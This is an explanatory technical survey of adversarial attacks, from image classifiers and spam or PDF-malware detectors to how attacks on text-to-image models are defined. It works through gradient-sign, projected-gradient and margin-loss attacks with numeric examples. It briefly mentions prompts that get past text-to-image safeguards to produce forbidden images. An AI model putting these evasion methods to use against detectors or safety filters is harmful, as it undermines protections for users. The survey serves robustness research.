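# Adversarial attacks from classifiers to text-to-image models: the search for a nearby input that changes the output

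## Classifiers, text-to-image models and the terms of the problem

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a search for an input that is close to an ordinary one but changes the model's output. Researchers first defined such attacks for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of categories, and later extended them to generative models, which produce text, images or sound. A classifier returns one label, so it is easy to tell whether the output has changed. A text-to-image model, which makes a picture from a written description (the prompt), returns no label and produces a different picture on every run, so an attacker must first decide what counts as a changed output.

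### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier f takes an image x as a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, and a colour picture of the same size has three times as many values. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the usual form of f in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The network computes one raw number per label, and a final function, the softmax, turns these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The predicted label f(x) is the one with the highest score. If the scores are 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox", then f(x) is "cat".

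The label alone doesn't show how close the decision was, so both training and attacks use a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the desired answer. A common loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the score for the desired label. If the right answer is "cat", a score of 0.70 for "cat" gives a loss of 0.36, and a score of 0.30 gives a loss of 1.20. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters over many images, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image.

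The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Suppose an image has only two pixels, x = (0.50, 0.50), and the gradient there is (2.0, −0.5). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the loss, and darkening the second by 0.01 adds about 0.005. The sign of each number shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel raises the loss, and its size shows how strongly the pixel affects it. Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training, finds all of these numbers in one backward pass through the network.

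### Two norms

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could swap the cat photograph for one of a dog. The limit applies to the size of the perturbation, which is the difference x′ − x between the altered and the clean input. A norm measures this size. Suppose the attacker moves the two-pixel image from x = (0.50, 0.50) to x′ = (0.53, 0.46). The perturbation is then (0.03, −0.04). Its Euclidean norm is its ordinary length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Its maximum norm is the largest absolute change to any one pixel, 0.04.

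Perturbations of (0.03, 0.04) and (0.05, 0) both have Euclidean norm 0.05, but their maximum norms are 0.04 and 0.05. A limit on the Euclidean norm lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in a few pixels, whereas a limit on the maximum norm lets every pixel change by the full amount at once. Neither norm closely matches human vision, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no available distance perfectly measures perceived similarity.

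The norm also settles the best small step. With a maximum-norm budget of ε, the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this step as the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.04, it gives the perturbation (0.04, −0.04) and raises the loss by about 0.10. If the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited to 0.04 instead, the best step follows the gradient, falls almost entirely on the first pixel, and raises the loss by about 0.08.

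The effect is much larger with many pixels than with two. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a score that is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. Shifting each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε × m × n. The change in the score therefore grows with n, while the maximum norm stays at ε. Random noise of the same size does far less, because its effects on the sum tend to cancel. On a photograph, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label that GoogLeNet assigned. On handwritten digits they allowed a much larger ε of 0.25, and a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong.

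One explanation for why networks are vulnerable is that they behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption directly and found evidence against it, because networks are less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The gradient-sign attack still works, whether or not the explanation is right. But the gradient at x is a reliable guide only very close to x, so an attacker who moves further benefits from recomputing it along the way.

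### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image model G takes a prompt x and random noise z and produces an image G(x, z). Most attacks on these models published by mid-2024 targeted Stable Diffusion, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to reduce the computation needed to generate images. "Latent" refers to a compressed version of the image. The paper's text-to-image model shrinks each side eightfold, so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a 32 by 32 grid, and nearly all the computation happens on that grid.

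Generation begins when a text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into vectors. Rombach and colleagues trained their own text encoder, whereas Stable Diffusion uses one from CLIP, a separate model described below. The program then fills the latent grid, z, with random numbers from a normal distribution. At this point z contains no picture.

A denoising network then works on the grid. It was trained to predict the noise mixed into the latents of captioned images. To generate an image, the network estimates the noise in the grid, the program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, 250 times in some experiments by Rombach and colleagues. The text enters at every cycle through cross-attention, in which each place in the grid draws on the token vectors in proportion to how well they match it. After the last cycle, a decoder turns the grid into pixels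 in a single pass.

Cross-attention alone ties the image rather loosely to the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, supplied the usual remedy. At each cycle the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with a blank in its place, and the program combines the two:

estimate = blank + w × (prompted − blank)

With w = 0 the prompt has no influence, and with w = 1 the formula returns the prompted estimate. *Generative Models* (2026) describes values above 1 as also moving the process away from what the model would have drawn without a prompt. GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series adopted the method.

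An older technique, classifier guidance, steered the image with the gradient of a separate image classifier. Ho and Salimans remarked that this amounts to a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier, and wondered whether that was why the resulting images did well on classifier-based quality scores. The same question arises whenever a classifier is used to score images that were optimised against it.

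How random G is depends on the sampler, the rule for removing noise. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) describes a family of samplers in which a parameter σ sets how much fresh noise enters at each step. When σ = 0, no fresh noise enters, and a fixed procedure turns the starting noise into the image. Other samplers add new noise throughout, so for them z has to stand for all the random draws of a run. With z defined this way, the same prompt x and the same z give the same image. If z is drawn at random, G(x, z) is random. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) accordingly defines a text-to-image model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over images, in contrast to deterministic classifiers.

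### CLIP as a classifier

An image from G has no label, but another model can supply one. The usual choice is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose output vectors, or embeddings, lie in one shared space. Radford and colleagues trained both encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch of N pairs, training moved the embeddings of each image and its own text closer together, and moved those of the N² − N mismatched pairs apart.

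Closeness here means cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The CLIP similarity of an image and a text, two texts, or two images is the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings.

To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each label, such as "A photo of a dog." CLIP embeds the image and every caption, a softmax converts the image-caption similarities into scores, and the caption with the highest score gives the label. Like other classifiers, this one has scores, a loss and a gradient, and anyone can change its labels by typing new captions. A classifier used to label generated images is called a judge and written h, so h(G(x, z)) is the label it gives the image G(x, z).

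In 2021 the best CLIP model correctly labelled 76.2% of test images on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. This matched the original ResNet-50 classifier without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples on which ResNet-50 was trained. Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak at counting objects and at judging how far away a car is. Its accuracy also depends on how the captions are worded, and averaging over 80 caption templates raised it by 3.5 percentage points compared with a single template. A category name alone can be ambiguous. For example, "crane" names both a bird and a machine, and ImageNet has a category for each. CLIP's scores must add up to 1 across the listed captions, so a picture that fits none of them still receives a label.

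### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and succeeds only if f(x′) = t. The attacker can use the gradient in both cases, to increase the loss for the correct label in an untargeted attack or to decrease the loss for t in a targeted one.

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so targeted attacks are harder, though how much harder depends on the target t. Carlini and Wagner therefore reported results for a random wrong label, the easiest wrong label and the hardest.

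A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, still uses this distinction to classify attacks on a trained model's inputs. A black-box attacker can still use gradients by training a substitute on the target model's outputs, attacking the substitute, and trying the result on the target. Adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, which is why Carlini and Wagner considered it realistic to assume white-box access.

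"Targeted" also has another meaning in the literature on text-to-image models. In the survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, a targeted attack is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and produces a forbidden kind of image, such as nudity, while an untargeted attack makes the image differ in meaning from the one produced by the clean prompt. Success rates for "targeted attacks" may therefore refer to different tasks.

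### The four parts of the definition

*Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial machine learning in the era of large language models, argues that the field's newer problems are less clearly defined than the old one of small perturbations, and harder to solve and evaluate. The old problem starts with a clean input x that a classifier f labels correctly. An adversarial example is an input x′ within distance ε of x for which f(x′) differs from the correct label of x. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues posed the search as an optimisation problem, with the goal of finding the smallest change to x that makes f mislabel it.

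This definition has four parts: an input space, a norm, a budget and an output test. The input space is the set from which x′ may come, which for an image classifier is all lists of pixel values between 0 and 1. The norm and budget together define closeness, which is essential to the term. Carlini and Wagner note that audio that a speech recogniser takes for a command, but a person does not, is strictly speaking not an adversarial example if it resembles no original recording. The output test compares two labels, and anyone can carry it out by running f once.

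The last part is the assumption that the correct label has not changed. The definition compares f(x′) with the correct label of x without checking the correct label of x′, relying instead on the closeness of the two inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this assumption in two ways. First, they argued that no sensible classifier should respond to a change smaller than the precision with which a camera or file records a pixel. Second, for handwritten digits, where their budget of 0.25 was far above that threshold, they argued that nearly all the pixels are either ink or blank paper and that people can still read the digits easily.

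## The closest misclassified image and the search within a fixed distance

An attacker can look for the closest input to the original that the classifier mislabels, or can set a maximum distance from the original and look for the most damaging input within it. Both searches first appeared in work on spam filters and malware detectors, where the attacker wants the classifier to label a malicious message or file as harmless.

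### Spam filters and malicious PDFs

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter gives every word a score, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if the scores add up to more than a threshold. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and loses some for each word changed. To maximise the net gain, the spammer looks for the altered message that gets through with the smallest loss, and sends it if the loss is less than the gain. Choosing the changes is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, but rounding the scores makes a good approximation practical.

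Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. At the lowest penalty they set for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 of the messages before the attack. It missed all 481 after the spammer added up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

This attacker knows every number in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered this unrealistic, so their attacker can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker wants a message that passes the filter and differs from an ideal spam message in as few words as possible. The search starts from a legitimate message that passes the filter. It moves towards the ideal message by undoing one difference at a time, or by replacing two differences with one, and keeps each change only if the message still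 passes. Lowd and Meek proved that the final message differs from the ideal one in at most twice the minimum number of words.

They tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack changed 23 words and needed 261,000 test messages against the first filter, and changed 10 words and needed 119,000 against the second. These medians leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a starting point, which made up 16% of runs for the first filter and 28% for the second.

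Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, objected to searching for the closest file that evades detection. A file that only just passes a detector is easy to stop, because the defender can shift the threshold slightly. Their attacker therefore minimises the detector's score for the file within a maximum distance of the original. The search follows the gradient towards lower scores and moves the file back to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step exceeds that distance.

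Biggio and colleagues applied this to PDF files containing malware. Removing content can corrupt such a file, so the attacker could only add keywords, and the distance was the number added. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a file past a linear detector. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to the networks' score being nearly flat far from the decision boundary, where the gradient gives almost no direction and the search stalls. When they added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate files, far more attacks succeeded.

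### The problem of Szegedy and colleagues

For images, the search for the closest misclassified input goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x with n pixel values and a target label t, they looked for the perturbation r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂

subject to f(x + r) = t and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean norm of r, and the altered image is x′ = x + r. The first constraint requires the classifier to give x′ the label t. If x already has that label, the solution is r = 0, so the problem is only interesting for other labels. An untargeted attacker can solve it once for every wrong label and keep the shortest r. The second constraint keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Without it, the solution might give a pixel an invalid value such as 1.3.

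The first constraint makes the problem hard. Labels are discrete, so for most images a tiny change to a pixel leaves f(x + r) unchanged, and the constraint doesn't show which way to move. The set of images with label t can also have an irregular shape, perhaps in several pieces, so an image that is closer to x than all its neighbours in the set may not be the closest overall.

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint on the label with a penalty:

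minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Unlike the label, the loss has a useful gradient. The number c is the weight on distance. A large c keeps the solution near x, where it may keep its old label, while a small c lets it move further and reach t more easily. A line search tries a series of values of c to find the one where the attack only just succeeds. Because c multiplies the distance, the closest adversarial example comes from the largest c that works, although the paper describes the search as finding the smallest. The smallest is correct when the weight multiplies the loss instead, as it does in later versions.

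For each c, they used an optimiser called box-constrained L-BFGS. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current image. Using the curvature as well gives better steps, but the full matrix of second derivatives would have over 22 billion entries for an image with 150,000 pixel values. L-BFGS instead estimates the curvature from the last few gradients. The "box" constraint keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1.

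The method would find the closest adversarial example if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but a neural network's loss generally isn't. The search therefore returns an adversarial example close to x, though a closer one may exist.

### A linear classifier with two pixels

For a linear classifier, one line of arithmetic gives the closest misclassified image exactly. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the classifier computes the score w·x + b with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. It returns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The image x = (1, 1) has the score 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, so the attacker has to lower the score by 2.

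The shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, and so parallel to w. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the perturbation as −(score) × w / ‖w‖₂², which here is −2 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.24, −0.32). This perturbation has length 2/5 = 0.4 and leads to the point (0.76, 0.68), where the score is 0. Any further step in the same direction changes the label.

Under the maximum norm, the attacker should darken both pixels equally. Darkening both by ε lowers the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the attacker needs ε = 2/7, or about 0.286. If distance is the sum of the changes, as in the PDF attack, the attacker should change only the second pixel, which has the larger weight, and darken it by 0.5.

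| Distance to minimise | Nearest boundary point | Sum of changes | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean norm | (0.76, 0.68) | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Maximum norm | (0.714, 0.714) | 0.571 | 0.404 | 0.286 |

The nearest adversarial example is thus a different image under each norm.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used the Euclidean calculation to attack neural networks. DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current image, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from there until the label changes. It was designed to measure a network's robustness by the size of the perturbation that fools it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest perturbation either.

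### What the 2013 search found

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, which is the Euclidean norm divided by √n. Across 64 photographs altered to make the network AlexNet misclassify them, the average distortion was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. AlexNet labeled all the altered photographs they printed "ostrich", and the changes were hard to see.

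They ran a more systematic test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each classifier, they recorded the average distortion that reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%. Three of the classifiers were linear and differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

| Classifier | Error on clean test images | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
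| Linear, moderate weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with a softmax classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Classifiers that were more accurate on clean digits were not more robust. The 100-unit network made less than a quarter as many errors as the best linear classifier, but slightly smaller distortions were enough to fool it. The linear classifier with very strong weight decay was the hardest to fool, but it misclassified a fifth of the clean test images.

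Random noise had far less effect. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial distortions of about 0.06 reduced it to 0%. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits, even though virtually every image has an adversarial example near it.

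They also tested whether examples made for one network fooled another. They described the share that did as relatively large, but at the minimum distance it was often small. Examples made for the 100-unit network raised the 200-unit network's error on the training images from 0% to only 6.6%. They also trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the training data. Examples made for the first caused 5.9% errors in the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the distortions from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused 2.7%. The error of a third network, which had different layer sizes but the same training data as the first, rose from 26% to 98%.

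This fits Biggio and colleagues' objection to minimising the change to the input. The closest adversarial example lies right at the boundary of the network it was made for, and another network's boundary is likely to be in a slightly different place. An attacker who wants the example to work on a model they can't inspect therefore has reason to move the input further than the minimum distance.

### Maximising the loss within a budget

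Most later work fixes the budget ε and maximises the loss for the correct label y:

maximise loss(x′, y)

subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here ‖·‖∞ is the maximum norm, though the same form works with other norms. The attack succeeds if the best x′ in the allowed region has the wrong label.

The fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, tries to solve this problem in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that it is exact for a linear classifier with two labels. In the two-pixel example, an ε of 0.2 lowers the score by at most 1.4, to 0.6, so no adversarial example exists within that distance. An ε of 0.3 lowers it by up to 2.1, to −0.1, which changes the label.

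Their argument about the number of pixels can also be stated as a distance. With n weights of average size m, cancelling a score s takes a change of ε = s/(m × n) in each pixel value. If s = 2 and m = 0.1, a 784-pixel image needs a change of about 0.026 per pixel, and one with 150,000 pixel values needs about 0.00013. Real classifiers don't keep the same scores and weights as images grow, so these figures only illustrate the trend.

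Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images altered by one step with ε = 0.25. Under the same attack, a deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. Many of these images were evidently well past the boundary, because the attack always moves an image the full distance allowed.

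The method needs only one gradient per image, whereas L-BFGS needs many for each value of c. This made it practical to keep generating new adversarial examples and training the network on them, a defence known as adversarial training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the deeper network this way, its error on one-step examples fell to 17.9%. However, they tested it with the same weak attack they had used in training.

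### Projected gradient descent

A stronger attack takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent. Each step is:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at xₖ))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns the image to the allowed region. For the maximum norm, this means clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value and to between 0 and 1. For example, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.02, the first step might brighten a pixel from 0.50 to 0.52. A second step in the same direction would take it to 0.54, but the projection cuts this back to 0.53. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step can reverse some of the change, which isn't possible in a one-step attack. The name includes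 "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) traces the approach back to Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors.

The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, so the result could depend heavily on the starting point. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at images far apart from each other but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher losses, but acknowledged that their search might have missed isolated higher peaks.

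They also used the attack for adversarial training and tested the trained networks against attacks of increasing strength. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the trained network had an accuracy of 95.6% against the one-step attack, 93.2% against 40 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 random starts. An ordinary network had an accuracy of 6.4% against the one-step attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. The trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against one step, 50.0% against 7 steps, and 45.8% against 20.

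The tests on these networks differed only in how hard the attacker searched. A network's accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against the worst image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks trained only on one-step examples with a large ε had no resistance to projected gradient descent, so a good result against the one-step attack can be badly misleading.

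For this reason, later evaluations combine several attacks. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) describes one such combination, AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes two versions of projected gradient descent, with automatic step sizes and different losses, and the attacks FAB and Square.

### The margin loss

Cross-entropy is an awkward loss for an attacker because it never reaches zero. In a search for the closest image with label t, it keeps rewarding a higher score for t even after t has become the top label, and so pulls the image further from x than necessary. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a loss that stops at a chosen point:

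margin(x′) = max(largest Zᵢ(x′) for i ≠ t, minus Zₜ(x′); −κ)

Zᵢ is the number that the network computes for label i before the softmax. Suppose these numbers are 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", and the target is "dog". The highest number among the other labels is 5, so the margin loss is 5 − 3 = 2. If the attacker changes the image so that "cat" gets 4 and "dog" gets 4.5, the difference is −0.5. With κ = 0, the loss is 0, because it stops falling once the number for "dog" equals the highest of the others.

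The full attack minimises ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c × margin(x′), where the weight c now multiplies the loss. Once the target label has the highest score, the second term is constant and the search only reduces the distance. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) identifies this as the advantage over cross-entropy.

With κ = 0, the result lies very close to the boundary, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that any slight further change may therefore undo it. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target leads by that amount, so with κ = 2, "dog" would have to lead by 2. The attacker accepts a larger perturbation to get a result that is harder to undo.

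Carlini and Wagner also removed the need to clip pixels. They write each pixel as ½(tanh(u) + 1) and search over u, as *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) describes. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays between 0 and 1 for any u.

Using the raw numbers also helps when a network is very confident. If the raw number for the correct label is 20 and the other two are 0, the softmax gives the correct label a score of about 0.999999996. In 32-bit precision this rounds to 1, so the cross-entropy for the correct label and its gradient are both zero, and an untargeted attack has no direction in which to change the image. The margin between the raw numbers is still 20, and its gradient has an ordinary size.

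*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) measured the effect on two small CIFAR-10 networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image when its loss was computed from the raw numbers before the softmax. When the loss was computed after the softmax, the success rate fell to 88.6% on one network and 93.4% on the other. Like the flat regions that stalled the attack on PDF detectors, computing the loss after the softmax can make a network look more robust than it is.

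The margin loss can also be used to search within a fixed distance. Mądry and colleagues combined it with projected gradient descent to attack their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network's accuracy was 46.8% under this attack and 45.8% when the attack used cross-entropy, so the choice of loss made little difference there.

### Four questions about the same ball

The images within distance ε of x form a region called a ball, whatever its actual shape. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, a paper that goes on to apply one of these ideas to text-to-image models, distinguish four questions about it:

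- Does the ball contain an adversarial example?
- How large can the ball be before it contains one?
- What is the highest loss inside the ball?
- What share of the ball is adversarial?

The second question is how far away the nearest adversarial example is, which Szegedy and colleagues also asked. The third is the fixed-budget problem. To answer the fourth, one chooses a probability distribution over the ball and finds the probability that a random x′ drawn from it has f(x′) ≠ f(x).

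The two-pixel classifier has exact answers to all four questions. Pixel values can't go above 1, so the maximum-norm ball around x = (1, 1) is a square with x at one corner. The loss rises as the score falls, so the lowest score can be used in place of the highest loss. The share is calculated by treating every point in the square as equally likely.

| Budget ε | Does an adversarial example exist? | Distance to the nearest | Lowest score | Adversarial share |
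|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No | 0.286 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 0.286 | −0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | Yes | 0.286 | −0.8 | 17% |

The distance to the nearest adversarial example shows whether one exists within any given budget. The lowest score shows this for only one budget, but it also shows how decisive the error is. The share measures how common adversarial examples are within the budget, which neither of the other two does. At ε = 0.3, an adversarial example exists, but only about 1 in 200 random points would be adversarial.

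On a real network, an attack gives only one-sided answers to the first three questions. Finding an adversarial example proves that one exists and sets an upper limit on the distance to the nearest one and a lower limit on the worst loss. A failed attack doesn't prove that the ball contains no adversarial examples. Proving that requires verification, which either computes limits on the network's output layer by layer or uses a logical solver on the whole problem. Zhang, Tang and colleagues note that these methods have trouble with large models.

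The share is easier to estimate, by drawing random inputs and counting the errors. Zhang, Tang and colleagues consider it the most practical measure, because it shows how robust a model is overall when adversarial examples exist, and because every real application tolerates some risk. This argument is good for accidental perturbations, such as sensor noise or typing errors, but much weaker for an attacker, who follows the gradient instead of drawing inputs at random. Szegedy and colleagues' 100-unit network made no errors on its training digits under Gaussian noise of 0.1, but their search fooled it on all of them with an average distortion of 0.058.

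## When a changed output counts as an error

If an attacker redraws a handwritten 3 until people read it as a 5, a classifier that changes its answer from 3 to 5 is right, even though f(x) and f(x′) differ. The usual definition of an adversarial example rules out such cases by keeping the perturbation budget small and assuming that no change within it alters the true label.

The problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed in 2013 doesn't include the true label, so it has to assume that this label stays the same within a short distance of the original image. Otherwise, the closest image that f labels t might be a genuine picture of t. The assumption also saves a lot of work, because a program can run f on thousands of altered images, but people have to find the true label of each one. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and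 colleagues, 2020) gives this labeling work as the reason researchers usually study small perturbations instead of every input that f gets wrong.

### Three definitions of a successful attack

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, noticed that papers on adversarial examples compare f(x′) with three different things. Let y(x) be the true label of x. In all three definitions x′ must lie within distance ε of x, and the attack succeeds under the following condition:

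- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ y(x)
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ y(x′)

The prediction-change definition does not use the true labels, and Diochnos and colleagues place the 2013 paper under it. Under the corrupted-instance definition, x′ is a damaged copy of x, and the classifier should still give it the true label of x. Mądry and colleagues' search within a fixed budget falls under this definition. The third definition requires x′ to be in the error region, the set of inputs that f labels wrongly.

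Each definition gives its own measures of risk and robustness. Risk is the probability that a random clean input has a successful x′ within the budget. Robustness is the average distance from a clean input to the nearest successful x′.

The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree whenever x and x′ have the same true label. For prediction change to agree with both, f must also label the clean input x correctly.

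A one-pixel image is enough to separate them. Suppose the true label is "light" if the brightness is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, but the classifier puts its threshold at 0.6. With a budget of 0.25, the attacker can make any of these changes:

| x → x′ | Predicted labels | True labels | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 → 0.55 | light → dark | light → light | Success | Success | Success |
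| 0.70 → 0.45 | light → dark | light → dark | Success | Success | Failure |
| 0.55 → 0.65 | dark → light | light → light | Success | Failure | Failure |
| 0.45 → 0.55 | dark → dark | dark → light | Failure | Failure | Success |

When the brightness changes from 0.70 to 0.45, the classifier is right both times, but two of the definitions count the change as a successful attack. The prediction-change definition also counts a change from 0.55 to 0.65, even though it corrects a mistake. A perfect classifier has no error region, so its risk under the error-region definition is zero. Its risk under the other two can still be high, because some images lie close to a true boundary between labels.

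The gap can be large even for a classifier that is almost always right. Diochnos and colleagues considered inputs with 100 features, each present or absent at random, where the true label is "yes" if certain features are all present. One standard learning algorithm starts by requiring all 100 features and drops any that are missing from a "yes" example. If the true rule involves 20 features, only about one input in a million is a "yes". A training set of 7,232 examples will almost never contain one, so the learned classifier still requires all 100.

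An attacker has to add about 50 missing features to get a "yes" from this classifier, so its robustness is about 50 under prediction change, and about the same under the corrupted-instance definition. Its robustness is only about 10 under the error-region definition, because once the attacker adds the missing features among the 20 that matter, the true label is "yes" and the classifier still outputs "no".

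Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default and regard the others as possible approximations when nobody knows y(x′). Adversarial examples still exist under this stricter definition. For uniformly random lists of n yes/no values, they proved that an attacker can raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50% by changing about 1.17√n values, or about 117 out of 10,000. The proof doesn't cover photographs, because they aren't uniformly random.

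### Digits that change while the prediction stays the same

In the last row of the table, the true label changes and the prediction doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues call such an x′ an invariance-based adversarial example:

f(x′) = f(x), y(x′) ≠ y(x), and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

They also require x′ to have a recognisable label, so an unreadable smudge doesn't count. They call ordinary adversarial examples, where the prediction changes, sensitivity-based.

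The classifier's gradient doesn't help much in finding these images, because the aim is to change what people see. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an MNIST digit and looked for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. They then moved the first image towards the second, within a limit on the size of the change. One version of the attack limited the maximum norm of the change to 0.3 or 0.4. Another aimed to change as few pixels as possible, by grouping the pixels that differed between the two images into clusters and changing only some of the clusters. The successful images from this second version differed from the originals in an average of 26 of the 784 pixels.

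Each automatic attack produced 100 images. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label that differed from the original.

| Method | Limit on the change | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
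| Automatic | As few pixels as possible | 55% |
| Automatic | Maximum norm 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | Maximum norm 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic | Maximum norm 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | Maximum norm 0.4 | 88% |

Carelessness alone doesn't explain the people's answers, since all of them agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified digits and over 90% agreed on each of the other two.

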